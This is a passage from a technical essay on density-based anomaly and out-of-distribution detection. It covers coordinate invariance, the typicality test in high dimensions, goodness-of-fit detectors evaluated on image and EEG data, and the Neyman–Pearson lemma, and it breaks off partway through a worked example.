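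Comparing detectors to classifiers leaves out the role of labels. A classifier can find the boundary between classes in any coordinates because each training example keeps its label when the coordinates change. A detector trained only on normal data has no labels, only a distribution of points, and a change of coordinates can turn that distribution into almost any other. So even if whether an event is anomalous does not depend on the coordinates, there may be no method of learning this from normal data that works in every coordinate system.

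*Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020), a blog post on the paper, argues that the principle's plausibility depends on the definition of an anomaly. If anomalies are defined as points with low density in the original coordinates, there is no reason to expect the rule to work in other coordinates. If being anomalous is a hidden property of each event, the task resembles classification and the principle becomes more reasonable, though it is still a very strong assumption. The post also questions the benefit of invariance to arbitrary coordinate changes over a method that works well in some coordinates and poorly in others.

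Its alternative is to require invariance only under the known symmetries of a problem. For example, rotating a whole system of particles doesn't change how the particles relate to one another, so a model should give the system the same density before and after. This requirement concerns how one model scores two inputs, whereas Le Lan and Dinh's principle concerns what happens when someone re-describes all the data. The symmetry requirement is much easier to satisfy, but it helps only where the user already knows which differences between inputs are irrelevant.

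### Scientists who can record only ranks

A stronger objection is that invariance would force a learner to ignore useful information. In the appliedAI TransferLab essay *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection*, Abu Zaid (2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment.

Some scientists have discovered a particle whose state is a number between 0 and 1. They know that all states are equally likely except in one of n equal intervals, where the density is half as high as elsewhere. They want to find this interval and have an unlimited supply of particles. However, their only instrument compares two particles and shows which has the higher state. They therefore compare each particle with many others and record the fraction that have a lower state.

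This fraction is the particle's percentile, and percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 whichever interval is thin. The scientists would collect the same kind of data in all n cases, so even infinitely many measurements could not change their beliefs about where the thin interval is. If they could measure the states directly, an ordinary density model would find the thin interval.

Suppose they get a better instrument but insist on an invariant learning algorithm. Converting states into percentiles is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates, so the algorithm must flag the same particles whether it receives states or percentiles. Since it cannot find the thin interval from percentiles, it cannot find it from states either, and the new instrument does not help.

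With ten intervals, the thin one contains 1/19 of the particles and each of the others contains 2/19. If the first interval is thin, the percentiles of its particles (written as fractions) run from 0 to 1/19. If the second is thin, their percentiles run from 2/19 to 3/19, and so on until the tenth, where they run from 18/19 to 1. These ranges do not overlap, but an invariant learner must flag the same percentiles in all ten cases. If it flags the range from 2/19 to 3/19, it is exactly right when the second interval is thin and completely wrong in the other nine cases.

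Abu Zaid proves a general limit. Averaged over the n cases, at most 2/n of the flagged region can lie in the thin interval, measured by length on the original scale. The proof has two steps:

- The candidate ranges of percentiles do not overlap, so their shares of the flagged percentiles add up to at most 1, or 1/n each on average.
- Converting percentiles back into states stretches the thin interval twice as much as the rest, which can at most double its share.

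The limit is 20% for ten intervals and 0.2% for a thousand. With ten intervals, an invariant learner does best by flagging all ten candidate ranges, which gives 18%, compared with 10% for flagging everything. The limit applies to the average, so a learner may do well in one case but must do badly in at least one other.

This example defines anomalies by their density on the original scale, and Le Lan and Dinh could object that no scale should be preferred over the others. But Abu Zaid also derives a result that doesn't depend on this definition. It covers any invariant learner whose output, given enough data, depends only on the distribution of normal inputs. Every such learner in effect converts inputs to the coordinates in which normal data are uniform on the unit cube, then flags whatever lands in a fixed region of the cube, chosen before the learner receives any data.

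In one dimension, this means the learner flags fixed percentiles, the same ones for children's heights, card payments and pump vibrations. It would use the data only to find the values at those percentiles. Reversing the direction of the scale is also a change of coordinates, so a learner that flags the top 2.5% must also flag the bottom 2.5%, and a clinic that cares only about high readings could not use it.

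In two or more dimensions, a detector has even less choice. Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 2 shows that a change of coordinates can exchange any two interior inputs without changing the distribution of normal data. An invariant learner receives the same distribution before and after the exchange, so it must flag both inputs or neither. Since this applies to every pair, it must flag all interior inputs or none. The only useful exception is an input outside the support of the normal data. Its density is zero in every coordinate system, so a detector can flag it without violating the principle.

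### Why the conclusion survives without the principle

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that the low-density rule rests on an unstated assumption about the coordinates. This follows from the rule's conflicting results alone, without the principle. In the example of the fleet of cars, the rule flagged the most economical cars in one unit and the least economical in the other. If the aim is to find faulty engines, at most one of these two versions of the rule can be a good detector, and the distribution of normal cars does not show which. Choosing a unit therefore amounts to guessing whether the faults will appear among the most or the least economical cars.

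Abu Zaid's result strengthens the conclusion. If an invariant learner cannot detect anomalies from normal data alone, any detector that succeeds must rely partly on the coordinates or on another assumption about the anomalies. Abu Zaid infers that the choice of features matters even more in anomaly detection than elsewhere in machine learning, and that practitioners are responsible for matching the features to the method. The essay would still require the definition of the task to be invariant, but not the algorithm. For instance, the probability that an input is an anomaly is the same in all coordinates, but calculating it requires knowing how anomalies are distributed and how common they are.

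Several later works accept that density depends on coordinates and work within that limit. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026), on searches for new physics, lists this dependence as an inherent limitation of outlier detection. *Machine Learning* (2025) warns that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good detection. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls density-based detection "inherently space-dependent" but defends it under an explicit assumption about how the anomalies are distributed.

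### Gradients with respect to model parameters

Others have tried to build scores that satisfy the principle. Dauncey and colleagues use the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which shows how the input's log-likelihood would respond to a small change in each parameter. This gradient is the same in all coordinates because a change of coordinates only subtracts log |det J(x)| from the log-likelihood, and that term does not depend on the parameters. This may also explain why likelihood works well for training models despite its problems as an anomaly score, since training by gradient descent uses only the gradients.

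Dauncey and colleagues expect anomalies to have large gradients, much as an outlier pulls strongly on a regression line. The natural way to measure a gradient's size is the Fisher information metric, which adjusts for how much each parameter's gradient usually varies. For their normalizing flow with 44 million parameters, storing the necessary matrix would take about 7,700 terabytes. They instead use the logarithm of the squared length of each layer's gradient. They fit a Gaussian to each layer's values on held-out normal data and flag inputs whose values have a low joint density.

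They trained models on five image datasets and tested each model on images from the other four, which gives 20 pairs. They compared their score with the typicality test. The table summarizes their AUROCs for Glow (a normalizing flow) and a diffusion model, on single images and on groups of five from the same dataset.

| Model | Images judged together | Pairs where the gradient score did better | Average AUROC, gradient score | Average AUROC, typicality test |
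|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1 | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Glow | 5 | 15 of 20 (1 tie) | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 10 of 20 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 11 of 20 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The gradient score is clearly better for Glow, but for the diffusion model neither method dominates. Invariance may not be the reason for the advantage. The typicality test uses one number per input, while the gradient score uses one per layer, and Dauncey and colleagues suggest that it did better on Glow because Glow has 1,353 layers and the diffusion model has 276. An invariant score can also fail. When the gradient score was used to detect single images of celebrity faces with a Glow model trained on ImageNet32, a varied collection of small photographs, its AUROC was 0.30, worse than guessing. Dauncey and colleagues doubt that a model trained on such varied images should be expected to reject other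 natural photographs.

A more basic limitation is that the method requires a family of models. A single exact density has no parameters to differentiate by, and the choice of a family containing it can change which inputs count as anomalous. The standard Gaussian, for example, belongs to the family of Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and any average. The gradient with respect to the average is x, so its squared length is x² and a reading of 0 gets the lowest possible score. The standard Gaussian also belongs to the family with average 0 and any standard deviation. The gradient with respect to the standard deviation is x² − 1, and a reading of 0 gets a higher score than 84% of normal inputs. Both scores are invariant and use the exact density, but only the second would make the jammed instrument look suspicious.

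The user's assumptions therefore enter through the model's parameters instead of the data's coordinates. Dauncey and colleagues caution that the parameters often encode assumptions about distances between data points, and that taking the gradient does not remove these assumptions. For instance, a network trained from scratch on HSV images would generally belong to a different family than one trained on RGB images, and the theorem would not guarantee that their scores agree. The method's last step is also a low-density rule, applied to the logarithms of the gradient lengths, and it could give different results if applied to another function of those lengths.

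### Invariant p-values and reference measures

Statisticians face the same problem when they check whether an observation could plausibly have come from a particular distribution. Like someone with a perfect density model, they know the distribution but have no information about anomalies. They usually use a p-value, the probability of a result at least as surprising as the one observed. For discrete outcomes, one can calculate it by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one. The version for continuous data uses densities instead of probabilities, so it depends on the coordinates. Flagging inputs with a p-value of 5% or less is the same as using the low-density rule with a 5% false alarm rate.

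Evans and Jang (2010), in *Invariant P-Values for Model Checking*, propose a correction based on the limited accuracy of measuring instruments. Because of this limit, each recorded value represents a small cell of possible values. If all cells have the same volume, the density at a point is proportional to the probability of its cell, and the p-value computed from the density approximates the one computed from the cell probabilities. A later change of coordinates stretches some cells more than others. Evans and Jang divide the new density by the factor this stretching introduces, which recovers the original density and therefore the original p-value.

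Their correction also covers summaries that discard information, such as a point's squared distance from the centre. It adds up the original density over all points that share the same value of the summary, so the answer depends on what the instrument measured. Suppose two coordinates each follow a standard Gaussian and the squared distance from the centre is 0.01. The p-value for the squared distance is 0.044 if the instrument measured the two coordinates, because very few cells lie on such a small circle, but 0.995 if it measured the squared distance directly, in equal steps. Taking the square root or the logarithm of the squared distance changes neither p-value.

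Evans and Jang thus achieve invariance by singling out the coordinate system in which the instrument's cells are equal in size. This gives a reason for preferring certain coordinates, which users of the low-density rule often lack, but the reason concerns the instrument rather than the anomalies. For example, the most economical cars count as surprising if a fuel gauge rounds to the nearest tenth of a kilometre per litre, but the least economical cars do if it rounds to the nearest tenth of a litre per 100 kilometres. The gauge's designer probably didn't choose the rounding with faulty engines in mind.

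The physicist Edwin Jaynes made a related correction to differential entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to the average negative log density. For the machine that fills bottles with 0.9 to 1.1 litres, the differential entropy is −1.6 in litres and 5.3 in millilitres (using natural logarithms), although the uncertainty is the same. Jaynes treated a continuous distribution as the limit of distributions over more and more discrete points. If m(x) describes how densely those points are packed around x, his correction replaces log p(x) with log(p(x)/m(x)). A change of coordinates divides p and m by the same stretch factor, which cancels in the ratio. But someone still has to choose m, and Evans and Jang's equal cells are one possible choice.

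### Discrete data

Relabelling discrete inputs cannot change their probabilities, so a detector that flags improbable inputs satisfies the principle. But even when the probabilities are exact, what it flags can depend on which inputs count as the same. Suppose a bank flags payments in any merchant category that accounts for less than 3% of payments, and that travel accounts for 6%. Renaming the travel category has no effect, but if the bank splits it into airlines (2.5%), hotels (2%) and car hire (1.5%), the detector flags every travel payment. If the bank merges gambling (1%) with entertainment (9%), the detector stops flagging gambling payments.

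Le Lan and Dinh think methods based on the probabilities of categories fit better with stating one's assumptions openly, because someone must deliberately divide up the inputs. This is convincing for merchant categories, which a bank can read and revise, but less so for digital images, where the division is a by-product of the file format. Rounding brightness to 256 levels determines which amounts of light count as equal. Renumbering the levels afterwards does not change the probabilities, but spacing them differently would have. When the levels are fine, the probability of an image is roughly its density multiplied by the volume of its cell, the set of inputs that round to that image. The ranking of images by probability therefore depends on the scale the camera used for rounding.

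## High density and typicality in many dimensions

In one dimension, the jammed instrument went undetected because its readings fell where normal readings are most common. In thousands of dimensions, a point can have the highest density and still be unlike nearly every normal input, so anomalies near that point have higher density than typical normal inputs. Several researchers therefore proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. This catches some anomalies that the low-density rule misses, but it also depends on an assumption about the anomalies.

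### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose that each of the 3,072 coordinates of a small colour image independently follows a standard Gaussian, with 0 standing for medium grey. Images drawn from this distribution look like coloured static, but its densest point is the plain grey image, where every coordinate is 0. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses a Gaussian of this kind to show that samples almost never resemble the densest point.

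An image's length, its distance from the centre, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the sum averages 3,072, and the usual length is √3,072, or about 55.4. Chance variations in the coordinates largely cancel out, so the length has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Practically all images therefore lie in a thin shell around the centre. The chance of drawing one with less than half the usual length is below 1 in 10⁴²⁰.

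The log-likelihood of an image x with length |x| is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) × log 2π − |x|²/2

The first term is the same for every image. The second is 0 at the centre and averages −1,536 among samples, so log-likelihood is about 1,536 nats (natural-log units) higher at the centre than at a typical sample. This makes the centre denser by a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷. The log-likelihoods of samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats.

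Samples rarely fall in the densest region because it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, so even a density 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher cannot make up for the lost volume.

Similar shells occur in real data. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports that, of 10,000 embeddings with 1,024 numbers each, 90% form a hollow sphere around their average. Trained image models also give their highest densities to images they hardly ever produce. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards high-density images and got blank pictures, cartoon-like drawings or blurry photographs, depending on the settings, although the training data contained no cartoons. In one dataset, a model's likelihood estimates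 had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. These densities come from trained models, so estimation error may explain some of the effect, but the Gaussian example shows that an exact model can behave this way too.

### Anomalies with half the spread

Suppose the anomalies follow a Gaussian with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5, like static at half the contrast. Their usual length is 27.7, and |x|²/2 averages 384 instead of 1,536. Under the exact model of the normal data, their average log-likelihood is about 1,150 nats higher than that of normal images. This gap is 29 times the standard deviation of log-likelihood among normal images, so the low-density rule ranks practically every anomaly as more normal than every normal image, giving an AUROC of effectively 0.

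With a single coordinate, the rule would still rank some of the same anomalies correctly, with an AUROC of 0.30. Each coordinate makes an anomaly look slightly too normal on average, and over 3,072 coordinates these small errors add up and completely reverse the ranking. This can happen even if the anomalies are not narrower in every direction. *Machine Learning* notes that normalizing flows can give anomalies a higher likelihood than training data if the anomalies lie closer to the peak in the directions where normal data vary least, since those directions can dominate the likelihood.

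### The typicality test

The typical set contains the inputs whose log-likelihood is close to its average under the distribution. More precisely, let H be the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over normal inputs, which is about 4,359 nats for the noise images. An input is in the typical set if −log p(x) is within a chosen distance ε of H. Information theorists defined this set for long sequences of independent draws, and the definition works for a single noise image because its 3,072 independent coordinates form such a sequence.

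Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a detector. Its anomaly score for a single input is

| −log p(x) − H |

For the noise images, this equals half the absolute difference between |x|² and 3,072. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test accepts images with lengths between about 54.0 and 56.8. It flags the plain grey image and nearly all of the half-contrast anomalies.

For a batch of inputs from the same source, the test averages −log p(x) over the batch and measures how far that average is from H. Averaging reduces random variation, so the test can detect smaller differences. If the anomalies had a standard deviation of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the test would flag 12% of single images but 98% of batches of 25, again with 5% false alarms. However, many detectors must classify each input as it arrives, and the next 24 may not come from the same source.

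For trained models, Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H by averaging over the training data. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for batches drawn repeatedly from held-out normal data. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches and all ten-image batches of SVHN house numbers, and about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

The test fails when the anomalies' log-likelihoods average close to H. With an autoregressive model trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged only 1% of 25-image batches of letters, compared with 5% of normal batches. With a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces. The CIFAR-10 images' score was even lower than that of held-out faces, so larger batches would not have helped.

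### Strange inputs with typical log-likelihoods

An exact model has the same weakness, since very different inputs can have the same log-likelihood. For example, a noise image with one coordinate equal to 55.4 and all the others equal to 0 has exactly the typical length, so it gets a typicality score of 0, the most normal score possible. But no sample looks like it, and fewer than one sample in 500 has even a single coordinate above 5 or below -5.

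A whole distribution of anomalies can go undetected in this way. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) starts from a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and moves each point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. A sample from the original Gaussian would almost never fall on that line, but the log-likelihoods of the moved points have the same distribution as before. The typicality test and the low-density rule therefore do no better than guessing.

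The typicality test depends on the coordinates as much as the low-density rule does. Replacing each coordinate of the noise images with its percentile makes their distribution uniform, so the test accepts every input, including the half-contrast anomalies it detected before. Le Lan and Dinh also show that their other construction makes the single-input typicality test flag only a ball of normal inputs, as it does with the low-density rule.

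### Is the centre a region to be suspicious of?

Normal inputs practically never fall near any particular point, whether at the centre or in the shell. The usual argument for the test treats their rarity near the centre as proof that an input found there is an anomaly, but a tiny ball around the plain grey image is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times more probable than a ball of the same size around a typical sample. The shell as a whole is more probable only because it contains so many such balls.

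Zhang and colleagues make this point with a distribution of independent yes-or-no outcomes, each with a 75% chance of success. Applied to 100 flips of a biased coin, it gives these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| All 100 flips are heads | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One particular sequence with 75 heads | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Any sequence with exactly 75 heads | 9% |

The typical set consists of sequences with about 75 heads and excludes the all-heads sequence. Zhang and colleagues replace one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence. The new set has the same number of members and a slightly higher total probability, but a detector based on it would accept all heads and flag an ordinary-looking sequence. If the goal is a small, highly probable set, the new one is at least as good. The typical set is distinctive because its members are almost equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues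 see no reason why a detector should need that property. They conclude that the typical set is an arbitrary choice for anomaly detection, and they consider estimation error a more plausible cause of trained models' failures.

Replacing one sequence would hardly affect a detector in practice, but the noise images allow a much larger replacement. The low-density rule accepts a ball of radius about 56.6, including its centre, while the typicality test accepts the shell between 54.0 and 56.8. Both regions contain 95% of the probability, but the ball has less than 1/50,000 of the shell's volume. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the typical set is not the smallest set with high probability.

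A better reason to flag the centre is that faults often have simple results. A jammed coin-flipping machine may produce nothing but heads, and a covered lens produces a plain image, whereas few faults would produce one particular pattern of static. This assumption about anomalies is sensible in many applications, but the normal data cannot confirm it. *SCOPED* (2025), which presents a detector for diffusion models, instead defines out-of-distribution inputs as those outside the typical set. That makes the test correct by definition, just as defining anomalies as low-density points does for Bishop's rule.

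Whether a region is probable also depends on how one groups the inputs. The all-heads sequence is less probable than the group of all sequences with 75 heads, but at least as probable as any one of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) recommends choosing the groups by modelling coarse features that separate the relevant anomalies from normal data and, ideally, make no other distinctions. In its example, a model that tracks the frequency of each dog breed treats a typical dog as 100 times more anomalous than a cat, which doesn't help someone looking for animals other than dogs.

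### Checking more than one number per input

The image with a single large coordinate passes the typicality test because the test reduces 3,072 coordinates to one number. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models for evaluating robots, points out that a typical Gaussian sample has many statistics close to their expected values, not only its likelihood. Later detectors check some of these other statistics.

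Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, test for correlations. They first turn an image into a sequence of residuals. Each residual is the difference between a coordinate's value and the model's prediction from the earlier coordinates, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. If the predictions are right, the residuals of normal images are uncorrelated. The test computes

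Q = D × (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²)

where D is the number of coordinates and ρ_l is the average product of residuals l places apart, and flags images with a large Q. Wang and colleagues illustrate the advantage over typicality with a sequence in which one pair of values repeats to the end. The pair is a random point on a circle of radius √2, so the average squared value is exactly 1 and the typicality test notices nothing. But residuals two places apart are identical, which makes Q enormous.

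In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the correlation test had a better average rank than the low-density rule and a two-sided likelihood test similar to typicality. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as anomalies, an autoregressive model gave AUROCs of 0.16 for the low-density rule, 0.69 for the two-sided test and 0.83 for the correlation test. Replacing that model with a simple multivariate Gaussian raised the correlation test's AUROC to 0.95. Wang and colleagues infer that the datasets differ mainly in low-level detail, which a detector can exploit without recognising what an image shows. When the anomalies came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other kinds of objects, the same two versions of the test reached only 0.58 and 0.60. A version that used the residuals of a variational autoencoder reached up to 0.84.

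### Goodness-of-fit tests in latent space

A normalizing flow offers another way to get many statistics from one input, because it maps normal data to a standard Gaussian in a latent space. Checking only the length of an input's latent vector is not enough. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and flagged just 35% of 25-image batches from SVHN, while their typicality test flagged 100%.

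Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use the fact that the coordinates of a standard Gaussian vector are independent and all follow the same bell curve. A single image therefore supplies 3,072 numbers that should look like independent draws from that curve. Their detector, SITN, works in four steps:

1. A flow converts the image into a latent vector.
2. The Anderson–Darling test sorts the vector's coordinates and measures how far their distribution departs from the bell curve.
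3. A second test treats the coordinates as a signal, breaks it down into frequencies, and divides the standard deviation of their strengths by the mean. The result is about 1 for independent coordinates and higher if correlations make some frequencies dominate.
4. Each result becomes a percentile among held-out normal images, and the higher percentile is the anomaly score.

Two independent tests that each flag 5% of normal inputs would together flag 9.75% of them, so Bomatter and colleagues use a second held-out sample to set the final threshold. They prove that the false alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the samples grow, even if the flow is inaccurate. They cannot similarly guarantee the detection rate without assumptions about the anomalies.

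The table applies these tests to the noise images, for which the exact flow can leave every image unchanged. "Yes" means a test with a 5% false alarm rate would reliably flag the input.

| Input | Low density | Typicality | Correlation test (Wang) | Anderson–Darling | Frequency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey image | no | yes | no | yes | undefined |
| Static at half contrast | no | yes | no | yes | no |
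| All length in one coordinate | no | no | no | yes | no |
| One pair of values repeated | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Normal sample with its coordinates sorted | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Exact copy of an earlier normal sample | no | no | no | no | no |

The correlation test misses the first three inputs because it flags only large correlations. At half contrast, Q falls to about a sixteenth of its usual value, and for the image with one large coordinate it is 0, since every product of two different coordinates is 0. The Anderson–Darling score averages about 1 for normal inputs but is about 250 at half contrast and nearly 1,200 for the image with one large coordinate. This score does not depend on the order of the coordinates, so only the correlation and frequency tests detect sorting.

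SITN, which combines the last two columns, catches the first five inputs. The sixth could be a frame that an intruder recorded earlier and now replays to a security camera. It is a genuine normal sample, so any test of single inputs gives the same result for it as for the original. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that every such test is powerless against some source of anomalies.

The goodness-of-fit approach also does better than typicality on a uniform distribution. A flow that converts each percentile back to a Gaussian value would restore the noise images and make the half-contrast anomalies detectable again. But this depends on the flow, because by Le Lan and Dinh's second proposition, two perfect flows can place the same input at different points in the Gaussian. A perfect flow could send the anomalies to a patch of the shell small enough to be as improbable as the region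 they came from. Bomatter and colleagues argue that inputs from improbable regions cannot become typical noise because the flow preserves probability, but this does not follow for individual inputs.

In practice, detection depends on how trained networks happen to process unfamiliar images. Images that failed the frequency test had checkerboard patterns in their latent vectors, while those that failed the Anderson–Darling test still had visible patches of flat background in theirs. Some plain-looking CIFAR-10 images produced similar patches and caused false alarms, which Bomatter and colleagues attribute to the network's architecture.

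### Results on photographs and brain recordings

Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with the low-density rule, the typicality test and density of states estimation (DoSE). For flows, the log-likelihood is the sum of the latent vector's log-density and the log of the stretch factor, and DoSE scores how unusual these three numbers are. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) repeated the comparison on electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each input was a two-second recording from 19 channels, or 3,800 numbers, and the anomalies were altered copies of normal recordings. The table gives AUROCs from both papers.

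| Normal data | Anomalies | Low density | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | celebrity faces | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | same images, altered contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | same images, JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
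| EEG | frequencies above 15 Hz filtered out | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| EEG | two channels swapped | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| EEG | frequencies below 2 Hz filtered out | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The 15 Hz filter most resembles the half-contrast example. It makes the recordings smoother by removing the fast fluctuations. The low-density rule ranks them almost perfectly backwards, and the typicality test corrects nearly all of the error. Swapping two channels leaves the log-likelihood near its usual range, so the typicality test does little better than guessing.

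SITN has the highest AUROC in every row except altered contrast. Its Anderson–Darling test would easily detect a loss of contrast in the Gaussian example, but SITN is less successful at this with a trained flow and real photographs. It was also poor at detecting mild changes, such as the filter at 2 Hz. Bomatter and Gouk found that DoSE narrowly beat it in two settings on a second EEG dataset.

The typicality test also has a problem with photographs, because their log-likelihoods vary much more than those of the noise images. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) report in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* that an image's probability varies significantly with its content. When Bomatter and colleagues pooled test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both the most likely and the least likely images came from CIFAR-10, the normal data. The images that the typicality test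 ranked as most anomalous were mostly simple CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds.

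## Why the best test also needs a model of the anomalies

All the detectors described so far score an input only against the normal data. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the test that detects the most anomalies at a given false alarm rate depends on the distributions of both the anomalies and the normal data. Everyday judgements about which improbable events are suspicious show the same dependence.

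### Improbable and surprising events

A bridge hand consists of 13 cards from a pack of 52, and Schultz calculates in *Understanding the Math Behind Bridge* that there are 635,013,559,600 possible hands. Every hand dealt therefore had a chance of about 1 in 635 billion, but nobody is surprised, because one of these improbable hands had to turn up.

In 1948, the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a surprise index to allow for this. The index is the sum of the squares of all the outcomes' probabilities, divided by the probability of the outcome that occurred (Cook, 2024, *A surprising result about surprise index*). If all outcomes are equally probable, each scores 1, however many there are, so no bridge hand is surprising. For the number of legs of a randomly chosen person, two scores about 1 and any other number scores much higher.

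For any one distribution, Weaver's index ranks the least probable outcomes as the most surprising, just as the low-density rule does. It also depends on how we describe the data. For 100 fair coin tosses, all heads scores 1 if we record the full sequence, as every sequence does, but about 7 × 10²⁸ if we record only the number of heads. *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis* (Howard, 2009) proposes a related measure for checking a model when no alternative is available.

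In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), the philosopher Paul Horwich uses alternatives to explain when an event is surprising. For example, 100 heads in a row make us doubt that the coin is fair. *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?* (Baras, 2019) quotes his condition: an event E is surprising only if it substantially lowers the probability of the circumstances C that made it seem improbable. Horwich continues as if this were the same as there being an initially implausible alternative under which E would be highly probable. Baras treats these as two conditions and reports that Horwich considers the first the official account.

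The first condition also requires a rival explanation. By Bayes' rule,

P(C | E) / P(C) = P(E | C) / P(E)

The left side is below 1 only if E is less probable under C than it is overall, which means that E must be more probable if C is false than if C is true. As Baras points out, E need not be highly probable if C is false. In one of Baras's examples, E has a probability of only 0.5% if C is false, but that is nine times its probability if C is true, and observing E lowers the probability of C from 90% to 50%.

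Baras also compares two sequences of ten die rolls, 1642346124 and 5555555555. A fair die produces each with a probability of about 1 in 60 million. Suppose one die in a million always lands on the same face, and each face is equally common among these loaded dice. Ten fives are about 10 million times more probable from a loaded die than from a fair one, so a die that rolls them has a 91% chance of being loaded. A die that rolls the mixed sequence can't be loaded in this way.

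Some philosophers dispute Horwich's definition of surprise. *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) argues that it misses important features of surprises. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman hold that a surprising fact must be both unexpected and significant to the person. A lottery winner may well be surprised without suspecting that the draw was rigged. But a detector only has to decide whether to doubt that an input came from the normal source, and Horwich's condition fits that task well.

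In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) raise the more relevant objection that people notice surprises before they have an explanation in mind. Someone surprised by a brick coming through their window, for example, had probably never considered that this could happen. The paper proposes that people are surprised by patterns where they expected randomness. With 30 coin tosses, for instance, "thirty zeros" is a short description of one result, while most results have no description shorter than the full list.

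This account implicitly contains a rival distribution that favours simple outcomes, although nobody has to name it in advance. Maguire and colleagues presume that simple patterns are much more common under other mechanisms than in random draws. Comparing description lengths also amounts to comparing two distributions. If a description of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, the difference between two description lengths is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

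### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Let p(x) be the density of normal inputs at x and q(x) the density of anomalies. Their quotient q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, among all tests with a false alarm rate of at most α, none has a higher detection rate than the test that flags x when

q(x) / p(x) > k

where k is set so that the false alarm rate is exactly α. (If many inputs have a ratio of exactly k, the test may need to flag a random share of them to reach α.)

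Suppose we divide the possible inputs into tiny cells. Flagging a cell adds its share of the normal inputs to the false alarm rate and its share of the anomalies to the detection rate. If one cell contains 1% of normal inputs and 4% of anomalies, and another contains 2% and 5%, the second contains more anomalies. But flagging it adds only 2.5 percentage points of detection for each point of false alarms, compared with 4 for the first. A user with a fixed limit on the false alarm rate should therefore flag the cells with the highest ratio of detection to false alarms first and continue until reaching the limit.

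The formal proof takes only a few lines. Let r\*(x) be 1 where the ratio test flags x and 0 elsewhere, and let r(x) be the probability that some other test flags x. Then for every x,

(r\*(x) − r(x)) × (q(x) − k p(x)) ≥ 0

Where q is greater than kp, r\* is 1, so neither factor is negative. Where q is less than kp, r\* is 0, so neither factor is positive. Integrating over all x gives

detection rate of r\* − detection rate of r ≥ k × (false alarm rate of r\* − false alarm rate of r)

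The right side cannot be negative, because the ratio test uses the whole budget α and the other test uses at most α. The ratio test therefore detects at least as many anomalies as the other test.

The ranking of inputs depends on q, but the user does not need the exact value of the ratio, because any score that ranks inputs in the same order gives the same test. The user also does not need to know how common anomalies are. El-Yaniv and Nisenson similarly observe that the share of anomalies does not affect the choice of strategy in their version of the problem.

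### One perfect density model and three kinds of anomaly

Suppose again that the normal data follow a standard Gaussian exactly and the false alarm rate is 5%, so that the low-density rule flags everything beyond ±1.96. The best test is different for each of the following kinds of anomaly:

- If anomalies are uniform between −10 and 10, q is constant there, so the ratio is 0.05/p(x) and grows towards both tails. The best test is the low-density rule. (Beyond ±10 the ratio is zero, but normal readings practically never go that far.)
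- If anomalies follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 centred on 1, the ratio is exp(x − ½), which rises steadily from left to right. The best test flags everything above 1.645 and ignores the left tail.
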